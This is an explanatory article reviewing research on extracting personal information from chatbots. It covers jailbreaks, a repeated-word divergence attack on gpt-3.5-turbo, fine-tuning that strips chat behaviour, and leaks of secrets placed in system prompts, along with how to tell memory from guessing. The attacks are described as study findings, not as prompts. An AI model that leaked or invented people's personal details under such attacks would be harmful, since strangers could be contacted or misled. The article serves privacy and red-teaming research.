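When a request includes five examples, a reply can count as an approximate match just by repeating them. The researchers print a reply from Mistral that lists the five example addresses and then states that no address was provided for the sixth person, whose address they had asked for. They rightly present this as a failed attack, but it meets their definition of an approximate match.

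A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model gave out an address. Without examples, the layered-story jailbreak produced no refusals on Vicuna, but it produced no email endings either.

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, use a stricter procedure in a study of extraction without jailbreaks. They collect every distinct string in the output that is formatted as an email address or phone number, whether real or invented, and count as verified only those that appear in both the original Enron emails and the Enron part of the Pile. Unlike a format check, this shows that the detail was in the training data.

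### Secrets in the system prompt

*PIG* tested its attack on commercial models in a separate experiment that did not involve memorized data. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 85.7% on Claude 3.5. When the system prompt included an instruction to follow a privacy policy, the rates fell to 77.1% and 31.4%.

In that experiment, the researchers put a short list of made-up people and their secrets, such as social security and bank account numbers, into the system prompt, then asked for one of the entries. A model that didn't refuse only had to copy the answer from the prompt. Such a leak is a serious risk for a business that puts a customer list in its chatbot's instructions, but a model with no personal information in its weights could fail the test just as badly. Wang and colleagues ran the Enron test only on the four small open models.

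### Tests on newer models

Few researchers have repeated such tests on newer chatbots and checked the answers. In October 2026, *PrivacyEvalClaw* (Nakka, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still described jailbreaks for private information as little studied, and cited only the two studies above as examples. The rates from 2023 could be too low or too high for current products, because larger models tend to memorize more, but developers have had years to train their chatbots against public jailbreaks.

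*PrivacyEvalClaw* used 55 jailbreak strategies to ask five open models for 70 kinds of personal detail, from passport numbers to medical records, about 50 people drawn mainly from the Enron emails. Third-party developers had altered two of the models to stop them refusing requests. The experiment produced 125,000 replies.

To the researchers' knowledge, none of the details they asked for were in the original Enron emails. They also had no true values to check the answers against. Human annotators still judged that 218 of 350 sampled replies disclosed the requested information. A passport number given for an Enron employee counts as a disclosure, even though it is quite possibly invented. The 62% figure therefore measures how often the replies looked like leaks and does not measure recall accuracy.

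Even that is hard to measure automatically. Nakka and colleagues compared the human annotators' labels with those of 12 guard models, which companies use to flag unsafe text. The guard models' majority verdict matched the human label only 51% of the time, no better than chance. The best single language model used as a judge matched it 80% of the time.

In one example of such an error, they asked a model for a person's taxpayer number in an encoded form, and the reply decoded to "Aladdin:open sesame". One guard model gave the decoded text as a nine-digit number and flagged a leak. Another flagged the reply on the grounds that any encoded answer might count as disclosure. A study relying on either guard model would have recorded a successful attack, although the reply contained no taxpayer number.

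Researchers have mostly tested more recent commercial models for other risks. *VisualLeakBench* (2026) covers GPT-5.2, Claude 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, but the personal details are in images shown to the model, so it only has to repeat what it has just received, as with the secrets in the system prompt. Before the researchers added a protective instruction, GPT-5.2 disclosed the details in 38.2% of cases and Claude 4 in 74.4%.

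## How can one tell a memory from a guess?

A chatbot can correctly guess someone's email address. Suppose Ilse Tarrowby, the piano tuner, takes a job at a piano maker called Harnwell, where every employee's address has the form first.last@harnwell.example. A model that has learned this pattern from other employees' addresses will probably write ilse.tarrowby@harnwell.example, even if her address appears nowhere in its training data.

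An attacker can also supply the pattern. If the prompt lists five of Harnwell's colleagues with their addresses, the model can guess hers by copying the format, even if her name wasn't in its training data.

Phone numbers are much harder to guess than email addresses. Even if a person's number starts with the same six digits as her colleagues' numbers, 10,000 endings are possible, and with no clues there are up to ten billion ten-digit numbers. A correct phone number is therefore much stronger evidence of memorization.

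To tell memory from guessing, researchers need to compare the model with a baseline that guesses from the pattern alone, and test the model on people absent from its training data. They also need to keep clues out of the prompt, switch off retrieval and check the answers against the true details, but few studies take all five steps.

### What a simple rule can guess

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* compares language models' answers with guesses from a simple rule that builds email addresses from common naming patterns. The researchers gave models from the open GPT-Neo family the names of 3,238 people in the Enron emails, along with the domain of each person's address (the part after the @). They left out Enron addresses because the company's first.last pattern made them too easy to guess.

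| Example addresses from the same domain | Correct, largest model | Correct, simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 15.8% |
| One | 30.5% | 42.9% |
| Two | 35.7% | 45.5% |
| Five | 37.1% | 46.9% |

The last column shows that 37% does not necessarily indicate a serious leak. The rule did better without any memorized addresses, and all but 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers with five examples followed a standard pattern, so the model could have guessed them. Guessing may also explain the large gains that Wang and colleagues saw when they added five examples to their Enron prompts.

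The researchers also tried prompts with neither a domain nor examples. The best one recovered 40 of the 3,238 addresses, or 1.24%. On an equally large set of addresses that were not in the training data, the success rate was 0.19%, or about six addresses. If the two sets were equally easy to guess, around 34 of the 40 correct answers depended on the training data. Only four of the 40 departed from a standard pattern, so dismissing every answer that fitted a pattern would have thrown out most of the apparent memories.

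Examples can reveal part of the answer as well as its format. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) found that the 3,333 people in a widely used version of this test shared only 404 email domains, and that the 30 most common domains covered about 45% of them. Examples picked at random would therefore often include the domain of the person being tested. To prevent this, the researchers kept only one person per domain. After removing unclear names, they had 64 people to use as examples and 308 to test.

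In the published version of the study, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got at most 3.9% of these addresses right from prompts containing only a name. Adding examples to the prompt raised this to about 8% at best. The results varied widely with the choice of examples, and two well-chosen ones did about as well as 32. Testing only one set of examples may therefore give a misleading rate, and reporting the best of many sets will overstate the rate an attacker could expect.

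### When the prompt gives the answer away

Text before a phone number on a web page often contains similar numbers. Luo and colleagues measured this overlap by finding the longest string that the prompt and the target detail share, and dividing its length by the length of the detail. If the recital programme lists a fax number that shares its first nine digits with Tarrowby's ten-digit phone number, the score is 0.9, and the model has only one digit left to guess.

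They gave their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the 100 tokens that preceded each detail in its training data. It completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average overlap was 0.85 for the phone numbers it got right and 0.18 for those it got wrong. The researchers found that many successful prompts contained a fax number or extension that differed from the answer by only one or two digits. In a separate test that started from people's names, the few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and the digits of each were part of an email address in the prompt.

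When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts that contained less than half of the detail to be recovered, the models recovered almost nothing in any of the 32 languages. They conclude that earlier studies mistook much guessing for memorization.

For these fairly small and old models, that seems right. But the overlap limit excludes some real memories. If an address consists mostly of its owner's name, any prompt that gives the name contains more than half of the address, so the test would discard it even if the model had memorized it. The comparison with details outside the training data is more convincing. The models also reconstructed some of these details when the overlap was high, and the probability they gave to the correct answer rose with overlap in much the same way whether or not they had trained on it.

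### Finding people the model has never seen

It is hard to find suitable people for this comparison with a commercial model. Even people who first appeared online after the training cutoff may not be suitable. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that published cutoff dates aren't always accurate, and that newer material differs from older material in other ways. For example, newer employees might work for newer companies with less familiar address formats, so the model would do worse on them even if it had memorized nothing about the older group.

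Another option is to make up names and check that they don't belong to anyone well known. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study of automated text labelling, screened its control names against Wikidata, a public database of notable people and things. This works for celebrities, but it would miss someone like Tarrowby, who wouldn't be in Wikidata even though her recital programme could be in the training data.

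Zhang and colleagues suggest planting a random identifier instead. Suppose a website owner draws a number at random from N possibilities and puts it on a page before the developer collects training data. Later, a researcher ranks all N numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If the model never trained on the drawn number, its ranking doesn't depend on the draw, so the number has at most a k/N chance of being in the top k. With 10,000 possible numbers, the drawn number would land in the top 100 by luck at most 1% of the time.

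The last four digits of a real phone number are close to random. If a model had only the first six digits, its best guess at the rest would be right about once in 10,000 tries. A single correct number from one attempt would therefore be strong evidence of memorization, but a study that tested 10,000 people this way should expect about one correct guess by chance.

The identifier must also not have entered the training data from any other source. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that never trained on the Harry Potter books but would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an invented alternative, because so many other pages mention him. This is a problem for an author who wants to prove that a company used a particular book. It matters less to Tarrowby, because a model that learned her number from a directory site has still memorized it.

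These comparisons only work if the system can't look up the answer. With web search on, models can combine the traces a person has left on public websites, a risk that *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) examines. Saved conversations are another source, and one that is easier to overlook. If a researcher once typed Tarrowby's number into a chat, a correct answer the following week may come from there. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) notes that many commercial agents retrieve details about users from earlier chats, and that the companies' policies are often unclear about how long they keep this information and what deletion removes. A new account with memory and search turned off is therefore safer than an old one with its history deleted.

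### Planting invented records

The cleanest solution is for researchers to train a model themselves on biographies of invented people. No one can look up those biographies elsewhere, and the researchers know exactly how many copies of each biography the training data contained.

In the *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues randomly chose which made-up biographies to leave out of the training text. A model's answers about those biographies show how much it can guess, as do the answers of twin models trained without any inserted text. The twins sometimes gave the correct nationality from the name, because names and nationalities are correlated in ordinary text. Without this comparison, such answers would have looked like leaks. The birth dates, email addresses and identification codes were random, so correct answers about them are better evidence of memorization.

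A planted record can still mislead if the model learns to copy it from the prompt instead of recalling it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify questions from bank customers. They added 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. In some training runs the customer's message also contained the code, and in others the researchers blanked it out.

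After training, they hid the code in every message and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by probability. They report the result as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

A code that ranks first scores 13.29, the maximum. One that ranks 5,000th, which is typical of guessing, scores 1.

The median exposure reached the maximum after 16 copies when the code was blanked out of the messages during training, but was still below 1.2 after 64 copies when the code was visible. The model trained on the correct code just as directly in both cases, but when the code was visible, it could get the answer right by copying. When the researchers replaced the visible code with a different one, the model copied the new one every time.

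A useful test is to run the prompt with the secret shown, hidden and replaced. If the model outputs the replacement, it is copying from the prompt. If it outputs the original secret when the prompt contains no trace of it, it has memorized the secret.

Rates from planted records don't transfer easily to real people, however. In the same bank experiment, records with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 when every planted record had four copies, but reached the maximum when other records appeared more often. Later copies also had more effect than earlier ones in some training set-ups and less in others. Wei and colleagues found little interference between different kinds of inserted text during pre-training, so the effect of other records may be specific to fine-tuning or to records that closely resemble each other. Even if models need 16 copies to memorize an invented customer's code,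 they may memorize Tarrowby's phone number from fewer. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a low extraction rate under one test design doesn't establish a low risk under another.

### Memories that tests miss

Strict tests can also undercount memories. Researchers who can't see a model's training data often search public text for a match. If Tarrowby's recital programme has gone offline since the developer copied it, her correct number may match nothing in the researchers' collection, and they would count a real leak as a guess. These searches therefore give a minimum, and the true number of memories could be much higher.

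Exact matching misses anything the model rewords. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models sometimes paraphrase training passages. If a web page stated that Tarrowby "was diagnosed with multiple sclerosis" and the model answered that she has MS, a search for the original wording would find nothing. Exact matching can even miss a phone number, since the same number can appear with or without spaces and a country code.

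Accepting looser matches makes guesses harder to rule out again. In two of the settings in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, most of the correct email addresses did not come from verbatim memorization. The researchers attribute them to a learned association between the name and the address. That may be true of some, but a lucky guess based on a naming pattern would look the same.

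A test can also miss memorized information if it uses the wrong prompt. Wei and colleagues' models could often complete a planted identification code when given the rest of the biography, but given only the person's name, they never produced the code and usually wrote a generic sentence. The researchers also planted chats between invented users. For chats with 64 copies, the best model picked the correct username from ten options 34% of the time when given a description of the user. Given the username and asked for the description, it did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

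Waiting for a secret to appear in ordinary output is even less reliable. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) points out that models tend to memorize unusual planted text well but are unlikely to produce it in normal use, because it doesn't fit the kind of text they are generating.

### Automated judges

Jailbreak studies often produce thousands of replies, so researchers commonly use another model to decide which attacks succeeded. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of these automated judges with human labels on two sets of replies to harmful requests. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in the first set and 95.2% in the second. It wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes.

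Others were less reliable. On the second set, JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that called every reply a failure would have scored 78%, because only 73 of the 330 replies were successful attacks. More than a third of the replies that JailbreakBench's judge marked as successes were failures according to the human labels. Mistakes like these inflate an attack's reported success rate.

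For personal information, the judges' criteria are a bigger problem than their error rates. StrongReject scores non-refusals on how convincing and specific they are. JailbreakRadar can accept incomplete or even fictionalized content if it makes useful progress towards the request. Mu doesn't describe any of the six judges as checking facts. An invented phone number for Tarrowby would be specific and convincing, so it could get full marks. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with the human labels could make this mistake, because the labels also record whether the reply fulfilled the request, not whether its facts were true.

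A program can check contact details by comparing the reply with the true number or address. Health conditions and other details in free text are harder to compare automatically, but researchers can give a judge model the true answer and ask whether the reply matches it. Asking a model how private a reply seems doesn't show whether the reply is true, because a false medical claim can seem just as private as a true one. This applies even when models' ratings are close to people's on average, as in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), where models gave texts from ten datasets an average privacy rating of 2.6 and people gave them 2.4.

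### Harm from false details

The distinction between a memory and a guess may matter less than it seems, because a false but believable detail can also hurt someone. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) objected to replacing real names with fake ones because "they might actually be someone else's name". This worry was about a privacy tool, but it applies equally to details that a chatbot invents. If a jailbroken model makes up a phone number for Tarrowby, calls meant for her may go to a stranger. If it makes up an illness, she may find the rumour hard to disprove.

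So the compliance rate measures a real risk even when every answer is wrong. Recalled and invented numbers call for different remedies, though. Removing Tarrowby's page from the training data would help prevent a model from recalling her number, but wouldn't stop it from inventing one. A refusal prevents both, unless a jailbreak gets past it.

A correct guess can also harm someone, since a threatening email reaches the person whether the model memorized the address or guessed it. But if the model could guess the address, an attacker could have done so without the model, as *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* points out. The additional danger from memorization comes mainly from details that nobody could guess, such as a phone number. Even with these details, an attacker needs some way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. If only one in a hundred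 of a model's phone numbers is correct, an attacker who calls them all to find it may disturb 99 other people.

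## What comes out when the model stops behaving like a chatbot?

The jailbreaks described so far get the model to answer a question it would normally refuse. Another kind of bypass disrupts the chatbot behaviour that alignment training added, so the model goes back to continuing text as a base model does. The attacker doesn't ask for a phone number, so there is no request to refuse. Fragments of training data still appear in the output, and some of them contain personal information.

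Researchers measure how much of the output matches training data word for word, because compliance rate and recall accuracy are of little use without a question that has an answer. The attacker also loses most control over what the model outputs. That might not matter to someone who wants any email addresses at all, but someone looking for Ilse Tarrowby's number would have to wait for it to appear by chance.

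Nasr and colleagues developed two attacks of this kind in late 2023 and early 2024, for less than $300 in total. One causes divergence, in which the model stops doing its task and produces unrelated text. The other uses fine-tuning to turn a chatbot back into a text completer.

### A substitute for OpenAI's training data

OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so outsiders can't look up whether a passage was in it. In earlier work on GPT-2, researchers searched Google by hand and confirmed about 600 passages. Nasr and colleagues instead merged four large public collections of training text, including the Pile, into a 9-terabyte corpus. Much of ChatGPT's training data also came from the public web, so it should overlap heavily with this corpus.

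Reading through 9 terabytes for every passage would take far too long, so the researchers built a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a passage, a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the passage, and repeats, as a person might when finding a word in a printed dictionary. Searching nine trillion positions this way takes about 43 steps.

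They again required an exact match of 50 tokens, and they couldn't use the corpus to confirm text from the licensed or proprietary sources that OpenAI used. Their counts are therefore minimums, and may be far too low. In a check of 494 outputs, manual web searches identified just over 30% as memorized. The automatic search of the corpus identified 15%, although it counted only matches that covered at least 80% of an output.

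### Divergence in ChatGPT

To cause divergence, the researchers gave gpt-3.5-turbo an endless repetitive task, such as repeating a word. In one example, the model repeated the word correctly several hundred times and then began to write about something else. Most of the text it wrote after diverging was nonsense, but a small part was training data. About $200 of queries produced 27,171 different memorized passages. The model produced training text roughly 150 times as often as when the researchers prompted it with short pieces of Wikipedia text.

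The passages included poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code, abstracts of scientific papers and boilerplate. The longest, from a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters long. The model also reproduced a bitcoin address and web links containing long random strings that it was very unlikely to produce by chance. These matter for personal information because they show that a model can store and output an arbitrary string of characters, such as a phone number.

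More than 93% of the passages came out only once, which suggests that many others remained. A standard way to estimate this is the Good–Turing formula, which also works for problems like counting species:

chance that the next find is new ≈ number of items seen exactly once ÷ total number of finds

If a biologist catches 100 butterflies and 90 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the next butterfly will probably be a new species. By the same reasoning, more than seven in ten of the next passages extracted would have been new, because about 25,000 of perhaps 30,000 to 35,000 finds, including repeats, had appeared only once. Nasr and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method and also concluded that an attacker with a larger budget could extract far more.

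A pattern-matching program also flagged what looked like phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs (9.5%). This is an upper-end figure for apparent contact details, not a count of leaks. The program checks only the format, and the researchers don't report how many of the flagged details were in passages that matched the corpus, so the model may have invented some of them. They do say they recovered personal information about dozens of individuals, a much smaller number.

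The model can also combine genuine details incorrectly. In several outputs, it joined two memorized texts, such as two software licences. If it did this with two contact pages, Tarrowby's name could appear next to a stranger's number. Both details would come from memory, but an attacker who called the number would reach the wrong person.

### Other models and the patch

A model that abandons its task doesn't necessarily reveal training data. Nasr and colleagues tried the same kind of task on twelve open models, and all of them diverged from it, some very often. Pythia 1.4B diverged about 85% of the time but produced memorized text in fewer than 0.05% of cases. The 65-billion-parameter Llama produced memorized text in fewer than 0.14% of cases.

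The attack was also weak against other commercial models. It did not work on GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs came from memorized passages, which the researchers traced to 23 documents. The attack on Gemini cost $113, or about $5 per document, compared with less than a cent per passage for gpt-3.5-turbo.

It is not clear why gpt-3.5-turbo was so much more vulnerable. The researchers speculate that OpenAI trained it on the same text many times to get good performance from a model that was cheap to run. In a separate test, small open models that had gone through their training data more times reproduced a larger share of it. Repeated training would explain why gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized so much text, but not why a repetitive task made it reproduce that text. Some words used in the task led to more than 164 times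 as much training text as others.

The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023, reported it to OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days for a fix before publishing. They also shared their results with the developers of the other models. This attack no longer works, but the researchers warn that the general problem of divergence remains.

### What happens just before memorized text appears

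In November 2025, *Retracing the Past* offered a partial explanation of when divergence leads to training data. It links memorized output to high uncertainty about the next token. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, calculated from the probabilities p that the model gives to all possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is zero if the model assigns all the probability to one next token. It is 1 bit if the probability is split equally between two tokens, and 6.64 bits if it is split equally among a hundred.

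The researchers measured average entropy over the five tokens just before a memorized passage began and, for comparison, over the first five tokens of outputs that contained no memorized passage. When they prompted fine-tuned models with Wikipedia snippets, entropy averaged 7.21 bits before memorized text and 3.81 bits in the comparison outputs, equivalent to about 148 and 14 equally likely tokens. With prompts of random tokens, the gap was much smaller, at 6.64 against 6.10 bits.

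One weakness of these comparisons is that memorized passages often start well into an output, while the comparison figures come from the beginning, where a model may be more certain. The evidence from repetitive tasks is even weaker. In the paper's tests on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, such tasks produced exact training text in only one of 500 outputs (0.2%).

Deliberately raising the uncertainty is a better test. The researchers used the model's internals to search for inputs that kept entropy high throughout, then checked what the model wrote next. The table shows the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of verbatim training text.

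| Prompt | Llama 1 65B | Llama 2 70B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia snippet | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Input chosen to keep entropy high | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% |

The high-entropy inputs roughly doubled the rate on the two large models and raised it even more on the small one. This is fairly good evidence that confusing input makes a model more likely to output training data. A plausible reason is that when the input has no sensible continuation, the model outputs text it has strongly memorized, but the experiment doesn't test that.

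The paper goes further and suggests that memorized text doesn't appear without such a spike. This could only be true of attacks that don't target any particular text. If an attacker gives a base model the line that precedes Tarrowby's number in the recital programme, the model may continue with the right digits and assign them high probability.

The search for confusing inputs requires white-box access, so it doesn't work directly on a commercial chatbot. It also had little effect on aligned models without fine-tuning. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, it recovered exact text in 1.2% of outputs before fine-tuning and 3.0% after.

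The researchers did not measure personal information, but one of their examples shows a problem with looser matching. A model reproduced the standard text of a software download page almost perfectly, but the program name, date and file size differed from those on the page it was compared with. It may have memorized another page from the same site, or memorized only the template and filled in made-up details. Online directories also use a template, so a model could reproduce Tarrowby's entry nearly word for word and get only the phone number wrong.

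### Fine-tuning a chatbot to complete text

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to undo chat behaviour. Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 examples of continuing a text from its opening words. (OpenAI had given them special researcher access for GPT-4.) One set of examples consisted of ordinary documents from the Pile, and the other of passages that the divergence attack had already extracted from gpt-3.5-turbo. The training cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

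They then prompted each model with 1,000 five-token snippets from Wikipedia. The table shows how many of the outputs contained memorized text.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on Pile documents | After fine-tuning on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

This worked on GPT-4, where divergence had failed. It also worked without any request for private or forbidden material in the training examples or prompts.

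Almost none of the memorized text came from the examples the models had just trained on. After training on the extracted passages, GPT-3.5 produced no 50-token stretch from them. For GPT-4, 94 of 195,382 different stretches came from the examples, and these were mostly meaningless lists of two-letter strings. The rest of the memorized text must have come from earlier training.

Very few outputs contained contact details. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced them only after fine-tuning on the extracted passages. GPT-3.5 produced four phone numbers or email addresses in three outputs, and GPT-4 produced two in two outputs. Even if all six were genuine, they would appear in no more than 0.3% of outputs, compared with the 9.5% flagged after divergence.

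The prompts probably explain much of this difference. An output that starts from a Wikipedia excerpt tends to continue as an encyclopedia article, and encyclopedias rarely include phone numbers. *Retracing the Past* similarly criticizes Wikipedia prompts as biased towards public content. After divergence, by contrast, the model produced many kinds of web text. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had stored few contact details.

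Fine-tuning also gives an attacker back some control over which documents the model continues. Nasr and colleagues trained models to continue longer openings, then gave them the beginnings of particular documents. When they already knew that gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized a passage, the fine-tuned model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly more than 75% of the time. For excerpts from published books, which may or may not have been in the training data, GPT-3.5 did so for about 4% and GPT-4 for about 6%.

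Someone with a damaged copy of the recital programme could use such a model to try to fill in Tarrowby's number. They would still need most of the page, and the experiment didn't test whether a fine-tuned model can recover contact details this way.

### What Llama 2's missing text means

Fine-tuning brings back only part of the memorized text that the Llama 2 chat models had stopped reproducing. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of tokens in memorized passages from 0% to 1.44%, compared with 4.11% for the base model.

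Alignment training may have erased the rest or only hidden it, and the fine-tuning itself may have damaged some of it. An attacker might get more than 1.44% with better fine-tuning examples. The same model reached only 0.12% when the examples were Pile documents, so the choice of examples changed the result twelvefold. The better set consisted of passages that ChatGPT had memorized, which may have suited Llama 2 less well than ChatGPT.

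The total rates also don't show whether the fine-tuned chat model and the base model produced the same passages. A clearer test would be to collect passages the base model can reproduce and check how many the chat model can reproduce before and after fine-tuning.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* comes closer to this by testing the base, aligned and fine-tuned versions of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the same books. The base model reached 92% on the paper's measure of how much of a book a model reproduces. The aligned model scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%, a much fuller recovery than with Llama 2. The measure counts matches as short as five words, so all of these percentages probably include some coincidental matches.

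### Recovering forgotten email addresses

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, used fine-tuning to recover details about people they named. They trained gpt-3.5-turbo on ten real names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then asked for the addresses of 1,000 other people. The model gave 699 correct answers. With a published jailbreak and no fine-tuning, it offered an address 83.4% of the time, but never the right one. When they added five example addresses to the jailbreak, it offered an address 99.2% of the time, but still never the right one.

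The jump from zero to 70% probably overstates what fine-tuning adds. In the tests of ChatGPT from March 2023, a multi-step jailbreak had recovered 42% of frequent Enron addresses. Chen and colleagues tried eight published jailbreaks, but OpenAI had fixed most of them by then, and most of the addresses they got were not Enron ones. A stronger jailbreak might have narrowed the gap.

GPT-3.5 may also have guessed some addresses instead of recalling them. In the researchers' main Enron test set, about two-thirds of the addresses end in enron.com, and many of those follow an obvious pattern. If the GPT-3.5 sample had a similar mix, a model that had only learned the company's format from the ten examples might have scored close to 70%. The researchers saw this effect in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on the Enron emails. It got 35.19% of all the addresses right but only 3.71%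 of those outside the company.

Llama 2 7B complicates this explanation. After fine-tuning on 100 names and addresses, it gave an address for 98.2% of people and got none right. Chen and colleagues think Meta had removed the Enron emails from the training data, but other researchers have recovered Enron addresses from the same model. Even if the emails had been removed, a model that had learned the company's address format should have guessed at least a few correctly.

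The researchers attribute the recovery to a reversal of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material makes a model worse at something it learned before. They couldn't inspect GPT-3.5, so they imitated the process in GPT-2 models. They trained a model on the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia articles until it could hardly produce a correct address. GPT-2 XL's accuracy had fallen to 0.11%. Fine-tuning on 30 real names and addresses raised it to the 35.19% above.

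To see what had changed, they compared the internal states of a small GPT-2 model at each stage, using a similarity score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For names and addresses that weren't among the fine-tuning examples, most layers had changed little while the model was forgetting. The last layer had changed much more, and fine-tuning largely reversed that change. The model apparently still represented the forgotten addresses but could no longer output them.

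The most convincing results involve social security numbers, since a username gives no clue to them. Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on 30 examples raised the recovery rate from 0.06% to 2.08%, or from about one person to 34 out of 1,618. That rate is low but hard to explain by guessing. However, these models had learned the numbers in a separate round of training shortly before, while Tarrowby's number might appear once or twice among the trillions of tokens in a chatbot's training data.

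None of these tests included people who weren't in the model's training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained small open models on a set of Enron addresses, then on unrelated text so that the models partly forgot the addresses. They then fine-tuned the models on their own generated answers, so an attacker would need no real addresses. GPT-2 Medium's correct answers rose from 42 to 63 out of 100.

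The researchers then made the same changes to the weights of a matching model that had never trained on those 100 people. It got 13 addresses right both before and after the changes, so a model can guess roughly that many. Because the changes didn't help this second model, the first model's 21 extra answers seem to depend on its having seen the addresses. However, the researchers had worked out the changes on the first model, so they may have suited the second less well.

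Across six models with up to 4 billion parameters, the gain was between 6 and 21 addresses per hundred. It shrank sharply when Li and colleagues replaced the email addresses with answers unrelated to the names. Tarrowby's phone number is also unrelated to her name, so this method would probably do little to recover it. Training on real examples may work better, judging by the results for social security numbers.

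### Newer models and fine-tuning services

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and the best evidence on more recent commercial models comes from tests with books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their makers' services, and the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 through another company's. The training task was to expand plot summaries into prose, which a writing tool might well need to do. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row from any of the 81 test books. Afterwards, the models produced passages of more than 460 words from books that weren't in the fine-tuning examples.

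The paper's main claim is that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* rejects that figure, for good reasons. The figure counts five-word matches, which a capable model could produce by chance, especially when the prompt contains a detailed summary of the passage. The researchers also didn't test books published after the models' training, which would have shown how high the score goes without memorization. The critique does accept the long passages as real extraction.

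When the researchers fine-tuned models on one novelist and tested them on others, only 5.6% of the words they counted as reproduced were in passages of more than 50 words. The share was far higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline*, a popular children's novel, in passages of that length. Fine-tuning can still bring out memorized text in models from 2024 and 2025, but the amount varies widely from book to book.

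Neither paper measured personal information. Models reproduced more of a book the more popular it was, and Tarrowby's recital programme is far less popular than *Coraline*. The extraction was also expensive. The critique estimates that generating the text for GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, because the researchers requested 100 versions of every excerpt.

Some safeguards stayed in place after fine-tuning. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned an empty response for several well-known books, with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. This kind of check runs outside the model's weights, so fine-tuning doesn't remove it.

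Companies also differ in what they let customers train on. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock screened fine-tuning data for harmful content in 2025, while Google's Vertex AI did not. The companies may have changed these services since, and none of the experiments above used the models these companies offer at the end of 2026. Screening might not be enough anyway, because most of the plot summaries and web documents in these experiments would look harmless.

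## How much does a jailbreak add to an extraction attack?

A jailbreak makes a model less likely to refuse. An extraction attack supplies context that prompts the model to output what it has memorized, and often repeats the query because a model that answers wrongly once may answer correctly later. How much the jailbreak adds depends on how often the model refused without it and how well the prompt elicits the memorized information.

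### The arithmetic of repeated queries

Let c be the probability that the model answers a request instead of refusing, and r the probability that an answer is correct. One query then reveals the detail with probability cr. The probability that n independent queries all fail is (1 − cr)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − cr)ⁿ

Suppose 20% of the model's answers give Tarrowby's correct number (r = 0.2). The table compares a model that answers 1% of requests with the same model after a jailbreak makes it answer all of them.

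| Queries | Success if it answers 1% of requests | Success if it answers all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 2% | 89% |
| 100 | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 86% | nearly 100% |

With 100 queries, an attacker will almost certainly succeed with the jailbreak and probably fail without it. But an attacker could also succeed without the jailbreak by sending more queries. A 90% chance of success takes 11 queries with the jailbreak and about 1,150 without it. A program can send 1,150 queries cheaply, unless the company notices the refused requests and blocks the account.

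If r is zero, the result is zero for any n. Li and colleagues' results for infrequent Enron addresses came close to this case.

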